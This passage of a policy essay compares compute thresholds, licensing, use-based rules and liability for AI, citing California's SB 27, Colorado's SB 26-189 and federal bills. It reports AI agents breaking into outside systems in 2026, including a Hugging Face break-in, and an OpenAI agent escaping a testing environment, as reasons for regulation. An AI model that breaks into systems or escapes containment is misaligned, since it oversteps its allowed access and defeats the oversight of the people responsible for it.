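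The timing better fits a response to events in 2026, when AI agents broke into outside systems. The state's first yearly summary of SB 53 incidents can't have persuaded anyone, because it isn't due until January 2027. The Governor of California cited dozens of such break-ins when his administration recommended a power to cap AI self-improvement. White reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta, who sponsors SB 27, recently sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. A lawyer interviewed by Newsweek also linked the growing support for slower development to these events.

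The clearest first-hand evidence comes from Mowshowitz, who endorses SB 27 but writes that he would not have endorsed such a bill a year ago because he would have worried too much about a clumsy or overly aggressive regulator. He thinks events have since made that worry less important, and that self-improving AI could be less than a year away. Some employees of the companies concerned, including OpenAI's Jason Wolfe, also support the bill, and none of them needed SB 53 to change their minds.

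Reporting rules have also led to no further regulation, or been followed by less of it. The 2023 federal order required developers to submit reports, but the next president revoked it. In California, the stricter bill, SB 1047, came before SB 53. New York's RAISE Act was weakened before it became law. A government that is frightened enough can also skip reporting and impose limits directly, as in the 2023 proposal for a moratorium above 10²⁴ FLOP.

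The incidents probably explain why legislators wanted to act, and SB 53 helps explain how they drafted a bill so quickly. Blocking SB 53 might have delayed SB 27 by some months, but it would have done nothing about the break-ins and could have left legislators with a moratorium as the only proposal ready.

Thierer's concern applies more strongly to changes made under SB 27. Going from SB 53 to a compute cap requires a vote in both houses and the governor's signature, but once SB 27 became law, the Office of Emergency Services could tighten the limits every quarter, using the companies' monthly reports. The required findings would slow the office a little. Legislators who want a firmer check could write a minimum research share into the bill, or make any tighter limit expire unless they vote to keep it.

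## Compute rules compared with licensing, use-based rules and liability

SB 27 would place heavy restrictions on about five companies and none on anyone else. Other kinds of AI regulation divide the burden differently. Under licensing, a company needs government approval before it trains or releases a model. Use-based rules apply wherever someone relies on AI for a sensitive decision, such as hiring. Liability makes whoever caused a harm pay for it afterwards.

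A licensing rule can use a compute threshold, as in the permit proposals described earlier. Use-based rules and liability don't require anyone to measure the model.

### Licensing before training or release

A fine for releasing a dangerous model comes after the release, when the harm may be impossible to undo. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) argues for acting earlier, as governments already do with aircraft, power stations, drugs and banks. To get a deployment licence, a developer would have to show that it had met safety standards before releasing a model widely. A development licence would come before training and might require a risk assessment and protection against theft.

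They give several reasons for licensing development as well. Thieves can steal a model before its release, and companies use models internally or share them with small groups of testers long before releasing them to the public. Some developers may never sell a model, because they would rather sell what it invents. The case for covering internal use looks stronger since an OpenAI agent escaped from a testing environment in 2026. There are also precedents, such as the special certificate that an experimental aircraft needs in the United States before anyone can test it.

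Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licensing for the most dangerous activities, where other rules look inadequate. They thought it could overburden developers of 2023 models, and they suggested subsidies to help smaller companies comply. Others were more supportive of licensing, and *Certified Safe* (2024) lists OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, the RAND Corporation's Jason Matheny and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley among its backers.

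Later proposals are more specific about when a developer must stop and wait. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers three points: before training, before releasing a model's weights, and before offering access through an API, which lets customers use a model without downloading it. The developer would have to present a safety case, a structured argument that the model is acceptably safe, before development began. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would introduce licensing gradually. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and might eventually need approval, as they do for rocket launches. Regulation would start out about as light as the 2023 US order and could end as full licensing of the same companies.

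Two bills in Congress come close to this. One, Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. The bill would bar developers from deploying a model unless they comply, with a fine of at least $1 million a day for violations, according to its text on Congress.wiki.

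The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes much further. It would pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would then submit plans before development and get final approval before public release. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, adds that the department could define "advanced" however it liked and would have complete access to laboratories' data centres and computer systems. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. In September, Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass. Democrats have since won a majority in the next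 Congress, but Wilkins doesn't know whether moderates will support the bill.

A licensing office has to know enough to judge whether a model is safe, and there is no agreed test for that. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) doubts that one central regulator could do the job and expects it to defer to the companies, which understand the technology better. He also worries that other groups, such as lawyers, doctors and teachers, could lobby it for rules that slow AI down or require a licensed human to review its work. This is a good objection to a regulator with broad powers over AI products, but a weaker one to an office that may consider only weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

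The application would probably be a small part of the cost of licensing. The US Food and Drug Administration charges more than $4 million to review a new drug with clinical data, which is about 3% of the cost of a 10²⁶-FLOP training run. Delay could cost far more. If a new model would bring in $5 million a day, a 60-day review would postpone $300 million of revenue.

If the office wrongly approves a model, the public is exposed to it and may trust it more because of the licence. If it wrongly refuses one, customers lose a useful product, but few of them will know what they missed. Officials therefore have more reason to fear a wrong approval, and this tends to make licensing slower and stricter over time.

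### Rules on particular uses

Colorado passed a broad law on AI in sensitive decisions in 2024 but never put it into effect. The state repealed and replaced it on May 14, 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The replacement, SB 26-189, applies from January 1, 2027. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the new law as a shift from regulating the technology to regulating its results.

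The law covers automated tools that use personal data to help make important decisions about people. For a job applicant, it works like this, according to 葉 (2026), in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, a Taiwanese news report:

1. The tool's developer tells the employer what the tool is for, what its known limits are and what kinds of data it learned from.
2. The employer notifies the applicant before using the tool in the decision.
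3. If the applicant is turned down, the employer has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's part in it in plain language.
4. The applicant can correct wrong personal data and ask for a "meaningful human review".
5. The state's Attorney General enforces the law, and applicants cannot sue under it. Until 2030, companies normally get 60 days to fix a violation.

Similar duties apply to decisions about loans, housing, insurance, education, health care and public benefits.

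The government doesn't need to know how a developer trained the tool, but it does have to define which decisions the rules cover. Colorado's law applies when a tool "materially influences" a decision, and officials have asked the public whether that should be a low bar or a high one. This test is much more closely related to harm than a compute threshold is, but it is also much vaguer. A company can calculate whether it has passed 10²⁶ FLOP, but not whether a score materially influenced a manager.

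California's own rules on automated decisions start on the same day but have "vastly different thresholds" (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). They apply only to businesses that the state's privacy law covers, so many automated systems will fall outside them. A company that sells the same hiring tool in both states will have to apply two tests.

The cost of these rules rises with the number of decisions. Suppose an employer uses a tool to screen 20,000 applicants a year and rejects 19,000. If 2% of those rejected ask for a human review and each review takes half an hour, the employer needs 190 hours of staff time, or $9,500 at $50 an hour. An employer of this size can afford that, but thousands of employers would pay it, along with the cost of notices and explanations.

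Governments can also regulate uses by enforcing existing laws. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, prefers this approach, sector by sector, and says openly that he thinks the odds of an AI catastrophe are fairly low. Laws against fraud and employment discrimination, for example, apply whether or not someone used AI. This is the lightest option for developers because it creates no new paperwork.

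Ball agrees that enforcing existing law should be the main way to police misuse, but he gives an example of where it falls short. If AI agents committed 10,000 successful frauds in a day, the police would have to pursue each case, while the model's developer might owe nothing even though one change to the model could have prevented them all.

Mistakes under use-based rules usually do limited harm. A bad decision about one applicant can be corrected, and an unnecessary notice wastes a few minutes. But these rules do little against a general model that helps someone make a weapon, because no business declares that use and nobody requests a human review of it.

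### Liability after harm

Liability requires no list of dangerous models or uses. Someone who has suffered harm sues, the court examines the evidence, and a company that was careless pays. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as an inequality. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution when

B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. If a $1 million test would prevent a 1% chance of a $1 billion disaster, the expected loss is $10 million, so a developer that skips the test is negligent. The formula applies equally to models trained with 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP, and legislators don't have to update it as algorithms improve. Careful developers pay little apart from insurance and legal advice.

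But companies can pay only what they have. A start-up with $5 million in assets loses at most $5 million, so the 1% risk of a $1 billion disaster has an expected cost to it of only $50,000, far less than the $1 million cost of the test. Compulsory insurance would partly correct this, because insurers would charge reckless developers more, but legislators would again need a threshold to decide who must buy it.

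Victims may also struggle to prove their case. If a criminal uses a downloaded model to attack a hospital, the hospital has to show that the model made a difference and that the developer should be held liable for someone else's crime. If courts demand too much proof, developers have little reason to take care, but excessive awards could drive useful products off the market. No award would be adequate for a catastrophe that kills millions of people.

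A Senate draft from September 2026 would combine liability with earlier intervention by creating a duty of care for AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). With the duty written into law, victims would not have to argue that the developer owed them one, but they would still have to prove that the developer breached it and that the breach harmed them.

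Ball argues against relying on lawsuits to make frontier developers pay for harm, but he wants them to bear some of the cost. Under his scheme, private bodies authorised by the government would compete on cost and method to certify developers who chose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. The scheme is light because it is voluntary, but its success depends on the certifiers, since a victim of a badly certified model could lose the right to sue and get nothing in return. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom among certifiers, a danger critics also see in the evaluators proposed in Anthropic's draft.

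### What compliance would cost

Cost estimates are scarce, and they usually come from a regulator or an opponent of the rule. In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated the cost of the high-risk rules for an average AI system worth €170,000. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, published a much higher figure for smaller companies. Much of that figure was the cost of building a quality-management system from scratch, though many companies already have one.

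| Rule | Estimated cost | Who made the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US quarterly reports, 2024 proposal | 5,000 hours a year for all companies together, or $750,000 at an assumed $150 an hour | Bureau of Industry and Security, for the hours |
| EU high-risk rules, for the maker of one system | €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification | European Commission |
| EU high-risk rules, for a smaller company using such a system | Up to €400,000 | Center for Data Innovation |

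On the Commission's figures, the maker of a high-risk system would pay 5% to 9% of the system's value to comply. If euros and dollars are treated as equal, compliance for 50 to 85 such systems would cost as much as the entire American reporting scheme. This favours compute rules, but it compares paperwork for a few large companies with substantial safeguards for people whose jobs and loans are at stake. Outside evaluators, such as those in California's AB 1, would cost frontier developers much more than quarterly reports.

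Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complains on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that Colorado had published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs two months before the rules were due to start. The Chamber represents the businesses that would pay these costs, but the complaint is reasonable because the law affects so many of them.

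### Three products under each regime

Three invented products show what each regime would catch:

- A large laboratory has trained a general model with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for about $56 million.
- A start-up has trained a small general model on a larger model's outputs with 10²⁴ FLOP, for about $1.4 million. Anyone can download its weights.
- A company with six employees sells a tool that scores job applications. It trained the tool with 10²⁰ FLOP, for about $140.

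| Regime | Laboratory's model | Start-up's open-weight model | Hiring tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Licence required above 10²⁶ FLOP | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Licence required for any model an agency calls "advanced" | Probably covered before training and again before release | Covered before release if the agency's definition is broad enough | Not covered |
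| Colorado's use-based rules | Covered only when used for a listed decision | Covered only when used for a listed decision | Covered from its first use on applicants |
| Liability | After harm, and the company can probably pay | After harm, if victims can trace it to the model and the start-up can pay | After harm, mainly under discrimination law |

The compute threshold covers none of the three. Its supporters intend to exclude the hiring tool. Omitting the laboratory's model is more serious, because several of the most capable models of 2026 probably took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover that model.

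The start-up's model is the hardest to regulate. Adding the larger model's compute, as the EU does, could bring its total above 10²⁵ FLOP, but only if the start-up knew the larger model's figure. Use-based rules don't apply until someone uses the model to build a product for a listed decision. If a user makes a weapon with it, a lawsuit would probably bankrupt the start-up without covering the damage, and nobody could recall the copies.

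A broad licence could stop the release in time, but it would also cover many harmless models. The Sanders and Casar bill would ban systems with certain warning signs, including the ability to deceive humans, according to Roll Call. Read literally, that could apply to many small language models, since a model doesn't need to be very capable to lie convincingly. The department would have to narrow the definition or test an enormous number of models.

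### Does context matter more than compute?

Some critics think compute is the wrong starting point for legislation. Their best example is a risk-profiling algorithm that the Dutch tax agency used to look for benefits fraud. *Bigger Might Not Be Better* (van der Geest, 2025) describes how this simple system used details such as dual nationality and income, and wrongly flagged families as suspects. The agency pursued them for debts they didn't owe. Some families were separated, and some people killed themselves. No proposed compute threshold would have covered the algorithm.

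*Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* (Frazier and Reddie, 2025) makes the same point with vehicles. A Ford F-150 pickup driven carefully at 10 miles an hour is less dangerous than a small Fiat driven at 90 by an inexperienced teenager, and both drivers must obey the same speed limits. But some road rules also depend on size. American drivers generally need a commercial licence for a truck rated above 26,000 pounds, however carefully they drive. Regulators apply driving rules to everyone and a weight threshold to the vehicles that can do the most damage, which is close to what supporters of compute thresholds want.

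Sexual deepfakes and narrow scientific models also support the critics. Stable Diffusion, an open image generator released in 2022, took about 150,000 hours on A100 chips to train, according to its developers. At the chips' peak speed, that is at most 1.7 × 10²³ operations, about a six-hundredth of 10²⁶. People have adapted models of this kind to make sexual images of real people without their consent. AlphaFold 2 took even less compute, and a biological model of similar size could be dangerous even if it couldn't converse.

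Context-based rules suit the tax algorithm, because an agency knows when it is using software to judge people. They are harder to apply to a biological model in a private laboratory, since its user may conceal the purpose. Frazier and Reddie would therefore also examine a model's training data. Developers would disclose where the data came from, how old they are, which subjects they cover and how the model scores on measures of bias. An industry body could then rate models for particular uses, much as the video game industry rates games by age.

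Such ratings would help a hospital choose between honest suppliers, but because the scheme would be voluntary, they would do much less about a developer who ignored them. Auditing the data would also take money and experts, and developers would resist revealing what they trained on. Caputo suggests a mandatory rule limited to particularly sensitive biological data, which would probably be more useful against this danger.

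Supporters and critics of compute thresholds disagree more about priorities than about what compute can measure. Supporters mostly accept the critics' examples. The Transformer article says thresholds are poorly suited to non-consensual sexual images and racial bias, which need other approaches. Frazier and Reddie concede in turn that compute could still trigger closer scrutiny of a model's data and intended uses. Van der Geest would keep compute as a measure alongside tests of ability and assessments of a system's effects.

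This reply is convincing only if legislators pass the other laws or leave them in place. The FRONTIER Act would preserve states' use-based rules, but the Senate draft that Stan describes would override state AI laws. If Congress replaced use-based laws like Colorado's with compute-based duties for a few frontier developers, people whom small systems treat unfairly would lose protection.

### Narrow rules and broad rules

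A narrow rule saves money every year, but if danger appears outside it, the government may get no warning and have no power to act. A broad rule is likelier to catch the danger, and developers of harmless models pay for it even if the danger never comes. Extending a rule to smaller developers is worth the cost if

Δp × L > N × c

N is the number of extra developers, c is what each pays in a year, L is the loss from a disaster, and Δp is how much the rule lowers the yearly probability of that disaster. Suppose 2,000 developers each spent $100,000 a year on safety tests, for a total of $200 million. If the disaster would cause $1 billion in losses, the tests would have to lower its yearly probability by 20 percentage points to be worth their cost, which is hard to believe. For a $100 billion disaster, 0.2 percentage points would be enough, and for a $1 trillion disaster, 0.02.

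Nobody knows these probabilities well, and the calculation leaves out the value of lives and of the projects that small developers would abandon. It still shows why people who imagine different disasters reach opposite conclusions about the same rule. A lighter duty, such as reporting serious incidents, would change the calculation because it costs a developer almost nothing until an incident occurs. Legislators could apply it to all 2,000 developers at far lower cost than a testing requirement.

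A compute threshold is preferable only if the worst dangers appear first in the models trained with the most compute and governments can respond before smaller developers catch up. The models of 2026 make the first condition hard to believe at 10²⁶ FLOP, though it is still plausible at 10²⁵. Licensing makes sense if a single training run or release could do irreversible harm and officials can recognise a dangerous model in advance. People who doubt that officials can do this may still want a pause, but they have little reason to expect a licence to provide much safety.

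Use-based rules are the better choice for someone who thinks most harm comes from ordinary decisions about people, where the person affected can complain and someone can correct the mistake. Relying on liability requires more optimism, because harms would have to be small enough for companies to pay for, traceable to a developer, and frequent enough for companies to learn from them before something much worse happens.

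These beliefs are compatible for most products, because a government can regulate hiring tools by their use and the largest models by their compute. They conflict over models like the start-up's, which are cheap, general and impossible to recall. A broad rule would place a real burden on start-ups and universities, but people have reason to accept it if they think such a model could soon help kill thousands of people. If they expect only much larger models to have that ability for years, they can reasonably leave the start-up alone.
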